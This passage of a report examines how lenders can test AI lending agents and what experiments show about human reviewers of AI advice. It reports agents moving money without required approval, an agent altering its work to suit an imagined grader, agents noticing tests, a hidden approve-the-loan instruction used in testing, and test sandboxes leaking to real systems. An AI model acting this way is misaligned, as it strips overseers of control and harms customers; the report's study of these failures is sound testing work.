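Most of the agents succeeded on every attempt at far more tasks than they would have if their attempts were independent. They solved some tasks reliably and repeatedly failed others. On one of Rupawalla's tasks, which involved working out how much a customer could pay suppliers, all 32 attempts by the four models scored zero. On one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work outside banking, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right.

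The 66% figure is calculated for an agent whose errors are scattered at random. Another agent with the same 95% accuracy might always be right about 95 applicants in 100 and always wrong about the other five, so it would pass the eight-run test on 95 of the 100.

The lender needs to know whether the agent's errors are random or share a cause, because it can catch most random errors at low cost by running every file twice. Suppose an agent with 95% accuracy handles 5,000 files a month and so gets 250 wrong. If the errors are random, one run will be right and the other wrong on about 475 files, which the lender can send to an underwriter. Only about 13 files will be wrong both times. If all 250 errors come from a misunderstanding about unpaid leave, both runs will give the same answer on every file, so the check will catch none of the errors.

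Repeated runs of one case are also weak evidence of how an agent will handle similar cases. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on 33 office tasks, each in ten versions with the same task but different records. With each of four language models, an agent that worked through a set of prepared tools completed at least one version of 33% to 55% of the tasks, but it did not complete all ten versions of any task. Besides running the application with unpaid leave eight times, the lender should therefore test the agent on ten invented applicants who have different wages and took leave in different months.

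Agents can reach the same answer through different steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this separately from consistency of outcomes, because compliance audits are harder when the sequence of actions changes between runs. If the lending agent checks the applicant's debts on one run and skips them on the next, it may correctly refuse her both times, but skipping that check could lead to a wrong decision for another applicant.

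### Missing and misleading documents

Testers tamper with documents by removing a payslip, swapping in another person's, or hiding a sentence that tells the agent to approve the loan. The agent should usually stop and ask. HKMA describes banks that tested with misspelled, ambiguous and contradictory inputs, as well as inputs designed to mislead the model.

An agent can notice that it lacks information and proceed without it. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, a customer had sold a truck and wanted to keep some of the money for payroll, but had not said how much. On one run, Grok 4.7 asked for the amount, waited for the answer, and put the $6,000 the customer wanted in the operating account. On another run, it noted that nobody had given an amount but still moved all $10,105.91 into the account, and offered to change the split later.

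Rupawalla's scoring would also fail an agent that guessed $6,000 without asking. The lender should likewise fail an agent that assumes a missing payslip matches the other two, even if it happens to be right, because the next applicant's missing payslip may show unpaid leave.

### Scoring the answer, the reasons and the actions

Underwriters who did not build the agent score each run. They check the decision, the figures behind it and everything the agent did. They also check the reasons in the letter against the log.

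A reviewer who checked only the main decision would miss many failures. In Rupawalla's single assignments, the agents reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts, but in 173 of those, or 30%, they left required work undone. In one task, a customer was due credit for two returned payments, minus processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agents deducted the fees from the credit and then charged them again. Most of these attempts left the customer $344.20 short.

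A scorer who checks only the total can also miss errors. In another task, the agents had to divide $40,000 among three business partners. Every attempt paid out exactly $40,000, but Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 gave the partners the wrong shares in 15 of their 16 attempts.

Rupawalla's most important result for human review comes from nine tasks in which an agent had to get approval through a queue before it moved money. Agents moved money in 255 attempts and broke the approval requirement in 41 of them. In 31 of those 41, the agent acted with no approval. In five it exceeded the approved amount, and in five it paid $20.47 less than the approved amount. Grok 4.7 broke the requirement in none of its 67 attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon broke it in 17 of 64.

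The lender's own software should block each letter or payment until a person has approved that exact item, because instructing the agent to wait for approval is not enough to ensure human review. Testers should try to get the agent past this block.

These failure rates don't predict how often a bank's own agent would fail. Rupawalla built the tasks with help from language models, including some he tested, and Grok 4.7 played the simulated employee throughout. A bank might also do better with an agent designed for a narrower job. The kinds of failure are more useful to a bank than the percentages, because its testers can check their own agent for them.

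Few lenders have enough underwriters to read thousands of test letters, so language models can help score them. Rupawalla had two models judge the same attempts, and about 98% of the time they agreed on whether an attempt fully succeeded. But he cautions that agreement does not prove a grade correct, and both judges were among the models he tested. Two judges can make the same mistake, as can an agent and its checker, so underwriters should recheck a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

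Automatic text scores are even weaker evidence. One bank in the HKMA sandbox trained a model on 1,000 annotated examples to write suspicious transaction reports. Two scores that compare its wording with expert-written reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86. HKMA calls this excellent performance, and the model had clearly learned the style of such reports. But a report that named the wrong account could score almost as well as an accurate one.

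### The decision to release

The committee compares the results with the criteria and records its decision. A useful record includes the exact version tested, the result for each criterion, any exception and the person who accepted it, the permissions granted, and the changes that would require a new test. It should also cover rejected agents, so that another department doesn't unknowingly try one of them later.

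Suppose the agent meets every minimum score but gets the income wrong in nine of the ten test cases with unpaid leave. The committee could return it to the engineers for a clearer instruction, or release it with the 10% rule on income. If the committee chooses the rule, testers should rerun the edge cases with it switched on and count how many of the ten it stops and how many ordinary files it stops needlessly.

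The test record should include failed attempts. An agent that is right 80% of the time has a 17% chance of passing a test that requires it to get one case right in all eight runs. If engineers can repeat the test and submit the best of three results, the chance rises to 42%, even though the agent has not improved.

It also matters who ran the tests. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between a bank's own description of its agent, tests by the bank, and tests by a qualified outside assessor in the bank's environment. The lending product's manager may want the agent released by a certain date, so an outside assessor, or at least a separate team, is worth the cost for an agent that recommends refusing loans. The National Law Review reports that the FCA found some firms lacked formal processes to test, challenge and approve uses of AI.

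### What supervisors' test programs have found

Supervisors have announced more tests than they have published results for. Hong Kong has published the most results. In the first round of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) sandbox, ten banks tried 15 uses of generative AI, and most of the headline results are about speed. According to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*, preparing a report on a suspicious transaction took 30% to 80% less time, and producing a risk assessment report 60% less.

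Other figures from the round measure users' opinions, not error rates. According to an article carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, users rated 86% of outputs favorably and considered more than 70% of AI-generated credit assessments valuable references. An underwriter could find the agent's draft refusal valuable because it is clear and well organized, without noticing that the income is wrong. The banks also found that careful prompts reduced fabricated or inaccurate statements but did not eliminate them.

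HKMA has so far published only announcements about its later rounds. For the second round, it selected 27 uses from 20 banks to further examine using AI to control AI risks (HKMA, 2025). HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, from August 2026, lists 36 more uses from 30 financial institutions. HKMA runs that program with Hong Kong's securities, insurance and pension regulators.

In the UK, the FCA's AI Live Testing goes beyond a sandbox because it helps firms with both testing and live monitoring. The FCA planned to start with the first group of firms in October 2025 (FCA, 2025). Eight more firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). Their uses include payments by agents, credit score insights and detection of money laundering. The FCA expects to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so the program has yet to show how often these systems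 fail.

The FCA's October 2026 publication on good and poor practice draws partly on this program. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes 20 brief case studies and notes that they are illustrative. One firm used AI to refine its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, it tested it on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Other firms assumed their outputs were clear without asking anyone. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some firms deployed automated customer journeys without enough testing. The examples don't show how common these failures are.

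Singapore's main test program covers many industries, and the agency behind it regulates media and technology, not banks. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a 2025 pilot that matched 17 organizations with 16 testing firms. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test the whole system, not only its language model.

The publicized findings from Singapore's testing program are about how to test AI. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, says human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results. TechNode Global reports that risks often depended on the industry, language and organization, which made it hard to narrow down what to test. These findings support having the lender's underwriters write the test cases, since an outside engineer may not know that a month of unpaid leave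 is common or that the policy disregards it. Singapore has since made the program a permanent sandbox, which the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes as ongoing.

### What a sandbox cannot show

Rare cases may never appear in a test. If one applicant in 2,000 is paid partly in a foreign currency, a random sample of 500 past applications has a 78% chance of including none. The lender would then release the agent without having seen how it handles such an application, and would receive two or three of them a month. Testers can add rare cases they think of, but they may not think of the most dangerous ones.

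Applicants also change. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) presents a prototype for assessing credit risk and tests its scoring model on loans made after those it learned from. The default rate was 19.7% for loans from 2007 to 2016, 23.1% for 2017 and 15.8% for 2018. Some of that variation may arise because Tiwari left out loans that people were still repaying. Even so, a lender that tests its agent on last year's applicants could receive applications from quite different people after a large local employer closes.

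A complete system can get much less testing than its parts, as happened with the same prototype. Tiwari tested the scoring model on more than 56,000 loans. He tested the step that sends a question to the right tool on 45 cases, and it chose correctly in 43. He checked the combined workflow on one applicant. His stated aim was only to see whether the parts could work together, but a lender that stopped there would know almost nothing about errors that arise when one part passes information to another.

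A sandbox test also does not show how reviewers will behave in live use. Underwriters can take part, but they will know that it is a test, and they may have an afternoon to review 50 files instead of a queue of thousands. Hsu and colleagues therefore look to records from live use, including how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If those records show that people approve proposals automatically, the draft would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. The lending agent could pass its release test as an assistant to underwriters and, within weeks, be making the decisions in practice.

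Testing can distort an agent's behavior because language models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. Rupawalla recorded one agent that changed how it posted a credit to suit a grader it had imagined. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let agents reach real organizations' systems, so testers should confirm that a sandbox is isolated from outside systems before they try anything harmful in it.

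### When to test again

The OCC has noted that new models and edited instructions can make a release decision outdated. FairPlay's *What Makes an AI Agent Safe For Use?* lists two less obvious changes, a new document in the files the agent consults and a new permission for the agent. FairPlay sells testing services, but people who run such systems will recognize both changes.

Retesting everything after every edit would be wasteful. Hsu and colleagues sort changes into those that void a test result, those that call for a partial retest, and those that don't affect the result. Their examples of changes that would ordinarily void a result include a new field of use, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, and a new model that could alter the behavior tested. The lender could sort changes to the lending agent in advance as follows.

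| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New or updated language model | Everything, including repeated runs and pairs |
| New type of loan or customer | Everything, with new ordinary cases |
| Permission to send letters instead of drafting them | Everything, with extra attempts to get past the approval block |
| New database or tool | Missing and misleading documents, the agent's actions, and a sample of ordinary cases |
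| Edited instructions | All edge cases, repeated runs, and a sample of ordinary cases |
| Change in lending policy | Every case whose agreed answer changes, and cases close to the new limit |
| Removal or loosening of a fixed rule | Every case the rule used to stop |
| A cluster of complaints or overrides | New cases built from those files |
| New logo on the letter | Nothing |

Testers comparing an old version with a new one should run both on the same cases several times and compare the results case by case, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* does with paired statistical tests. Two versions could each be right on 98% of 500 applications but give wrong answers to ten different applicants, for example if the new one now handles unpaid leave correctly but has started to misread overtime.

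The lender may not hear about a change to the agent. Hsu and colleagues mention the option of letting approval lapse after a set number of days unless someone renews it on fresh information. That limits how long an unnoticed change can do harm, but an agent that changes the day after renewal could still run for the whole period. A lender can shorten the delay by running a small, fixed set of applications through the agent every night, including the unpaid leave case. If the agent has used $5,200 as the applicant's income for three months and one morning the log shows $4,100, the lender should stop the agent from recommending refusals until testers find out why.

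## Controlled experiments on people who review AI recommendations

A sandbox test can show a lender how often its agent gets an applicant's income wrong, but not how often an underwriter will notice the error. Researchers study reviewers with controlled experiments, in which they give many people the same cases, show an AI's advice to only some of those people, and compare the decisions. Because the researchers choose the cases, they can also include some where the advice is wrong.

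For example, a lender could give 200 underwriters the file of the applicant who took unpaid leave, and choose at random which 100 also see the agent's draft refusal. If 80 of the underwriters without the draft get her income right but only 50 of those with it do, the draft has probably misled about 30 people who would otherwise have been correct. The lender can't learn this from its logs, because every underwriter at work sees the draft.

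A good experiment compares people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Suppose underwriters get 80% of files right alone, the agent gets 95% right alone, and underwriters who use the agent get 90% right. The vendor could truthfully claim that its agent halved the underwriters' errors, even though underwriters using the agent made twice as many errors as the agent alone.

### Early experiments on loans and bail

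Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen tested how people use algorithmic advice in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They asked online workers to make predictions about defendants awaiting trial and about loan applicants. Some workers saw an algorithm's risk estimate, which Green and Chen presented in several ways. Green later argued that people cannot perform the oversight that many policies expect.

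However the algorithm was presented, participants could not reliably judge its accuracy or their own. They did not rely on it more when it performed better, and they responded to it in biased ways. An underwriter with the same weakness would change some good recommendations and accept some bad ones.

In a later experiment, Green and Chen asked 2,140 members of the public for decisions instead of predictions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) reports that risk estimates made participants more cautious about granting government loans, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. In the bail cases, the estimates made participants more sensitive to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. A risk estimate can therefore change how much weight people give to risk, even when it improves their predictions.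 An underwriter who sees "44%" at the top of every file might think more about default and less about whether the applicant deserves a closer look.

### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recruited people who made such decisions for a living, unlike Green and Chen's participants. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes its experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

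The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to serve as applicants whose performance they could measure. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a substitute for doing a job. Each was also offered a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300, and decided how much to repay, from nothing to the full 300. Every 100 points was worth €4.30.

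The researchers then trained AI models to predict from a profile who would do well. The fair version used age, education, income and a score from a short questionnaire that stood in for an interview. The discriminatory version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. In most pairs, the applicants differed in gender or nationality. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the discriminatory one. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade, with a plus, minus or equals sign for each characteristic showing how it affected the grade. The professionals could earn more by choosing applicants who solved more sums or repaid more.

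The researchers openly described the two versions. They warned the professionals who had the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Those professionals therefore had an advantage over most underwriters, who would have to discover such a bias for themselves.

The warning seems to have had little effect. Professionals rated the discriminatory AI about as fair as the fair one and were no less likely to follow it. Without an AI, they had favored women and Germans on average. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI it became a preference for men. However, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the peer-reviewed version of the study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias and that professionals with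 the discriminatory AI chose against Italians.

The result on gender needs some caution. When the researchers separated the effects of the AI's grades for each characteristic, the nationality grade clearly moved choices toward Germans, but the gender grade had only a marginal effect. Bankers working without an AI also showed no gender preference, so the average preference for women came from the human resources participants. A lender can't assume that a fair AI would change its underwriters' decisions in the same way.

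### Why the study's summaries seem to disagree

EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early summary from the Commission team that ran the study, reports that reviewers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that reviewers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its programmers had made it fair. This could give the impression that reviewers obeyed whatever the AI recommended.

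The full report shows that both summaries are accurate. When one applicant's grade was two levels above the other's, the largest gap the researchers allowed, professionals chose the applicant with the higher grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They would have reached the same rate by following the AI on one pair in ten and choosing at random on the rest. The early summary describes this low rate, and the later one adds that it was equally low for both versions.

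AI recommendations can change who gets a loan even when people mostly ignore them. Suppose bankers choosing between a man and a woman pick the woman in 52 of 100 pairs. If an AI whose recommendations favor men leads them to switch just four of those choices to the man, they will pick the woman in 48, and a slight preference for women becomes a slight preference for men. This could happen without any banker feeling that they had deferred to the AI.

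The early summary also linked the ignored advice to the professionals' own prejudices. Before they saw any applicants, 51% said they preferred men and 60% said they preferred Germans, and people tended to prefer their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices, but Gaudeul and colleagues found that the effect was about equally strong whether they had no AI, the fair AI or the discriminatory one.

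That finding eases a concern, described by Gaudeul and colleagues, that accurate advice from a fair system could help a prejudiced person discriminate. The experiment showed no sign of this effect, though the argument for it is sound. Suppose a banker choosing between a man and a woman will lend to the woman only if he expects her to repay at least two points more, and she would in fact repay one point more. With a perfectly accurate AI, he will always refuse her. If he has to estimate for himself, he will sometimes overestimate her repayments and lend to her.

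### What the professionals said afterward

The European Commission also wanted to know whether people who use AI in discriminatory ways do so on purpose or out of mistaken confidence. The researchers therefore interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each, had them repeat some of the choices while thinking aloud, and brought them together in small groups.

The interviewees could tell their own biases from those of their employers and society. But they saw their role as representing the employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own sense of fairness. An underwriter with this attitude may notice that the agent refuses too many seasonal workers and assume that the lender wants it that way. Giving her the authority to override the agent won't help much unless the lender also tells her that it wants such refusals corrected.

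Participants were most willing to rely on AI to analyze data, less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it assess softer qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. This is understandable, but it could leave the lending agent's error undetected. The mistake about unpaid leave looks like data analysis, so an underwriter might dispute the agent's assessment of an applicant's character and never question the $4,100 figure.

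The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. There were only 13 volunteers, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. They do suggest why a warning about discrimination may not be enough to change someone's decisions.

### Reviewers who did worse than the AI

The professionals lost money by ignoring the AI's advice. Bankers without an AI chose borrowers who repaid an average of 109 points, compared with 110 for bankers with the discriminatory AI and 107 for those with the fair one. If bankers had always followed the AI's recommendation, they would have received 120 points with the discriminatory version and 115 with the fair one. Recruiters with either AI chose applicants who solved about 60 sums, although the applicants it recommended averaged 65 with the discriminatory version and 61 with the fair one.

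The AI's advantage may be smaller than it appears from these figures. The researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants, and they acknowledge that this could make the models look better than they would be with new people. Also, without an AI, the professionals did only about as well as chance, probably because an applicant's age or education is a weak predictor of how much of a small experimental loan they will return.

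*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. People working with an AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and there were gains in tasks that involved creating content. Adding people usually made the results worse when the AI was better alone, but when the people were better alone, the combination usually did better than either.

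This pattern is awkward for lenders, which will mostly want to use an agent once it is more accurate than their staff. But results varied widely around the average. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. Most of the 106 experiments also predate language models that could write a convincing refusal letter.

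### Wrong answers from a language model

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people judge language models' answers on subjects they know little about. In their first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question alone, then questioned the language model GPT-3.5 about it, and then answered again, usually spending about seven minutes per question. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answers were right for exactly three of each person's four.

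Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time. On average, the odds participants gave to the model's answer rose about four and a half times when it was right, and still a little more than doubled when it was wrong.

Half the participants first read two arguments by a language model, one for each answer. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the other half's, but they were more likely to answer correctly when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation. A lender could test something similar by having the agent draft the best case for approval next to each refusal. For the applicant with the low payslip, that case would presumably include the two normal months, which might prompt the underwriter to ask about the third.

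Participants got the right answer 72 times despite the model's wrong one. In 40 of these cases, they had noticed the model contradicting itself, combined information from different questions, or both. The model's answers vary, and in another 20 cases it supported the correct answer this time and participants agreed with it, so some of what looks like good review was luck.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received GPT-4's list of points to research. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. GPT-4 had been right 75% of the time, so accepting its answers without research would have worked about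 as well.

The research also made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The paper's title refers to this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. An underwriter who has read that an applicant's income is too low may look for and find another sign that the applicant can't afford the loan, such as an overdraft.

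The researchers had written or altered the questions so that the freelancers could not find the answers by searching for the exact wording. An underwriter has an easier task because the payslips and the lender's policy contain the answer. The experiment suggests that extra time helps reviewers little if they lack the knowledge or evidence to find an error.

### AI help with debt cases in Los Angeles

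Reviewers did better in an experiment where the evidence was in the file. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in which the borrower never responded to the lawsuit. A court can then rule for the company that bought the debt, but in California it must first check that the company's documents meet certain requirements. For example, the company must prove the date of the last payment and have sued in time.

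The Los Angeles court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. The researchers examined 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first.

The researchers used a language model to build an assistant that checks each requirement. It finds relevant passages in the documents, confirms that the quotations appear there, and then writes a recommendation with links to the quoted passages. Sixty-six law students took 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant.

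Students with the assistant made the right decision on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for those without it. They also took less time, about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. On most requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though Worledge and colleagues did not show that this difference was statistically significant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but in a few cases accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that students without the assistant had judged correctly.

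The students with the assistant did better mainly because they rejected fewer valid cases. When checking the date of the last payment, students without it found 29 of 32 defects but also rejected about 42 of 172 valid cases. Students with it found 31 defects and rejected about 23 valid cases. The assistant's effect on detecting defects varied by type. When a company had asked for too much money, students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 errors, compared with 11 without it. For errors in the debtor's address, they caught 12 of 19, compared with 13 without it. With so few defects, a difference of one or two cases could easily be chance.

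A lender may learn more from the difference between the students and the court. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none over these requirements, although six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. Students without the assistant rejected the request in 8 of 11 reviews of cases with such defects, and students with it did so in 9. The students had more time than the court's attorneys and a checklist that the court didn't use, and they knew that researchers were studying their decisions. The experiment can't separate the effects of these advantages, but together they may have helped more than the AI did.

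### Warnings about biased advice in parole decisions

The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study received one general warning about the discriminatory AI. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning would work better if it came with each recommendation. The researchers asked 48 people with no special training to decide whether to release prisoners on parole. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a graphic showing how biased the AI was between ethnic groups.

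The researchers took criminal records from a Florida dataset and copied each record onto invented people of different races and sexes, so no group had a worse record than another. The AI's recommendations were also balanced across the groups. Any difference in how participants treated the groups therefore had to come from the participants.

Participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the graphics than when they decided alone. The graphics improved fairness only marginally over the balanced recommendations without graphics, so most of the benefit may have come from the balanced advice. Participants also performed the task better with the graphics.

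Daish and colleagues generated the bias figures in the graphics at random, half high and half low, so the figures had no connection to how any real AI behaved. The experiment therefore suggests that a visible reminder about bias can make people more careful, but it doesn't test whether they can use an accurate warning to correct a biased AI. A lender that put such a graphic on every file would also need to check whether its underwriters still noticed it after a month.

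### Deciding before seeing the advice

An underwriter who works out an applicant's income before seeing the agent's figure has her own number to compare with it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One design made participants decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and the others made them wait for it or request it. As a group, these designs reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a lender that chooses a design by surveying its underwriters might pick a less effective one.

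Answering before seeing the AI's answer offers limited protection when the reviewer's first answer is little more than a guess. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, everyone answered before consulting the language model and still moved toward its wrong answers. The experiment had no group that saw the model's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first helped. An underwriter who has calculated $5,200 from the payslips has a better reason to keep her figure than someone guessing at Lojban grammar.

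### Explanations that a reviewer can check

Experiments on explanations have produced conflicting results. Daish and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice but did not improve the accuracy of their decisions, and sometimes reduced it. In the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals mostly ignored the recommendations, even though each came with an explanation of what had raised or lowered the grade. In the Los Angeles experiment, accuracy was higher with explanations that included quotations, but no group received recommendations without quotations.

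The conflict may arise because reviewers can check some explanations but not others. A plus sign beside "income" describes the AI's reasoning but gives a banker nothing to check, whereas a reviewer can verify a quotation from page 2 of a legal complaint in a few seconds. Worledge and colleagues cite other research in which explanations that let people check the evidence made them rely less on wrong answers, while explanations that only described the AI's reasoning could make them rely on wrong answers more.

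The lending agent read the three pay figures on the payslips correctly but failed to apply the policy on unpaid leave. A good explanation would highlight those figures, but an underwriter could check every quotation and still approve the refusal. To help the underwriter catch this mistake, the agent would also have to quote the policy it applied to irregular pay, or report that it had found none.

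### Expertise

Years of experience did not protect the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study, but their task, predicting how fast a stranger adds numbers, was outside their expertise. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants with legal or medical experience did not do significantly better than the others. In Los Angeles, law students who were new to these cases did well after 80 minutes of training on the exact requirements. The experiments did not compare experts and beginners on the same task, but they suggest that knowing the rules for a particular decision matters more than general seniority.

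Recchia and colleagues also looked again at an older experiment in which people who consulted a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right than other participants. The researchers think many of those other participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

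This strategy works as long as the reviewer has information that the agent lacks. An underwriter who knows the lender's policy on unpaid leave can correct an agent whose instructions omit it. Once engineers add the policy, she loses that advantage, and the agent's remaining errors will tend to be harder for her to recognize.

### Time pressure

None of these experiments gave otherwise identical groups different time limits, so their evidence on time pressure is indirect. Recchia and colleagues cite a review which found that automation bias gets worse when people have more to keep in mind. An underwriter handling a queue, a chat window and a debt calculation together may therefore be more prone to it.

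The Los Angeles students had more than twice as long per case as the court's attorneys, and Worledge and colleagues are unsure what would happen with less time. A shorter limit could make the assistant more valuable for finding defects, because people without it could no longer read everything. It could also reduce the assistant's measured time savings. Hurried reviewers might also stop opening the quotations and lose their means of catching the assistant's mistakes.

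### Rare errors

In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the language model got one question in four wrong, and participants in the second experiment knew that its answers were sometimes wrong. The lending agent gets only one income in 50 wrong, so an underwriter has less reason to expect an error in any given file.

People may check less carefully when an AI is usually right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés each with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to choose the person the AI recommended. A lender that improves its agent could lose part of the benefit if its underwriters then pay less attention.

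Researchers use high error rates partly because they then need fewer file reviews. At one error in 50, observing 100 encounters with a wrong recommendation would take 5,000 file reviews, or more than 400 participants with 12 files each. But frequent errors may make participants more suspicious than reviewers at work, so the detection rates from such experiments are probably too optimistic for a lender whose agent rarely fails.

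### Stakes, shifts and liability

The participants had little to lose. Recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's study earned about €6 on average from their choices, and bankers about €4.40. The Los Angeles students received a $100 gift card and dinner. A real underwriter may lose her bonus for reviewing applications too slowly or her job for approving a bad loan, and a real applicant may lose the chance to buy a car.

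The evidence that money makes reviewers more careful is weak, though higher stakes might do so. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues offered half the participants a £6 bonus, which did not improve their accuracy. This was a poor test, because the bonus depended on whether GPT-3.5 became more accurate by imitating how they questioned it, and nobody earned it. In the second experiment, later participants could earn $15 for each correct answer. Those without the list of research points were right 74% of the time, the same as earlier participants who had no bonus.

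Liability could make reviewers more or less willing to challenge the AI. An underwriter who will have to answer for a wrongful refusal may check the applicant's payslips. But if her manager asks for a written justification only when she disagrees with the agent, approving its refusals will be safer for her. None of these experiments included a manager who penalized overrides, and reviewers could reject the AI's advice without asking anyone.

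The experiments were also brief compared with a reviewer's job. The Los Angeles study took four hours, including training, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals made 12 choices each. The freelancers worked for weeks, but on only 48 questions. An underwriter might read that many files every morning for a year. She might tire and approve more quickly, or learn which kinds of payslip the agent tends to misread.

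Reviewers can learn when to rely on an AI only if they find out when they were wrong. The Joint Research Centre's interviewees complained that they couldn't judge this because nobody had told them how well they or the AI had done. Lenders have the same problem with refusals, because they eventually learn which borrowers default but usually never find out whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

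## Records from lending and other working systems

Unlike experiments, records from working lenders cover loan officers who have queues, bonuses and managers, and whose decisions involve real money. But these records contain far more information about wrongful approvals than about wrongful refusals.

Most studies of these records also involve simpler systems than the lending agent. The software returns a score, a credit limit or an interest rate, without a letter explaining the decision. The studies can still show what happens when employees are free not to follow a machine's recommendation.

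### Repayment that nobody sees

Suppose the lending agent recommends refusing 2,000 applicants in a month, and underwriters lend to 50 of them anyway. A year later, 45 of the 50 are repaying on time, so the lender can conclude that most of these overrides were sound. But it has learned almost nothing about the other 1,950. It can't assume that 90% of them would have repaid too, because the underwriters presumably chose the 50 strongest cases.

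This is a selection problem, because the lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it approved. It could get around this by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it approved 40 of the 1,950 this way and 28 repaid, it would lose money on the other 12, but it could estimate that about 70% of the whole group would have repaid, give or take 14 percentage points.

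Mistakes like the one about unpaid leave are much easier to find. A second underwriter can reopen the file, apply the lender's policy and see that the agent used the wrong income, without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid. A lender that rechecks refused files can measure how often its agent breaks its policy. Most of the studies below measure repayment or profit instead, so the selection problem affects them.

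### People or software on car loans

The largest experiment, reported in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021), compared human underwriters with software that made decisions in their place. A large US car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013, kept its human underwriters, and randomly assigned each application to a person or the software. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans.

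The software's loans earned a profit of about 29%, roughly a tenth more than the 26.4% earned on the underwriters' loans. Its borrowers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. But they paid about 0.44 percentage points more in interest, which probably accounts for some of the lender's gain.

The underwriters' incentives may explain part of the gap. The lender had stricter terms for high-risk borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value. Just below that limit, underwriters accepted riskier borrowers and charged them less. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the underwriters' wish to win business from car dealers. After three years, the software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

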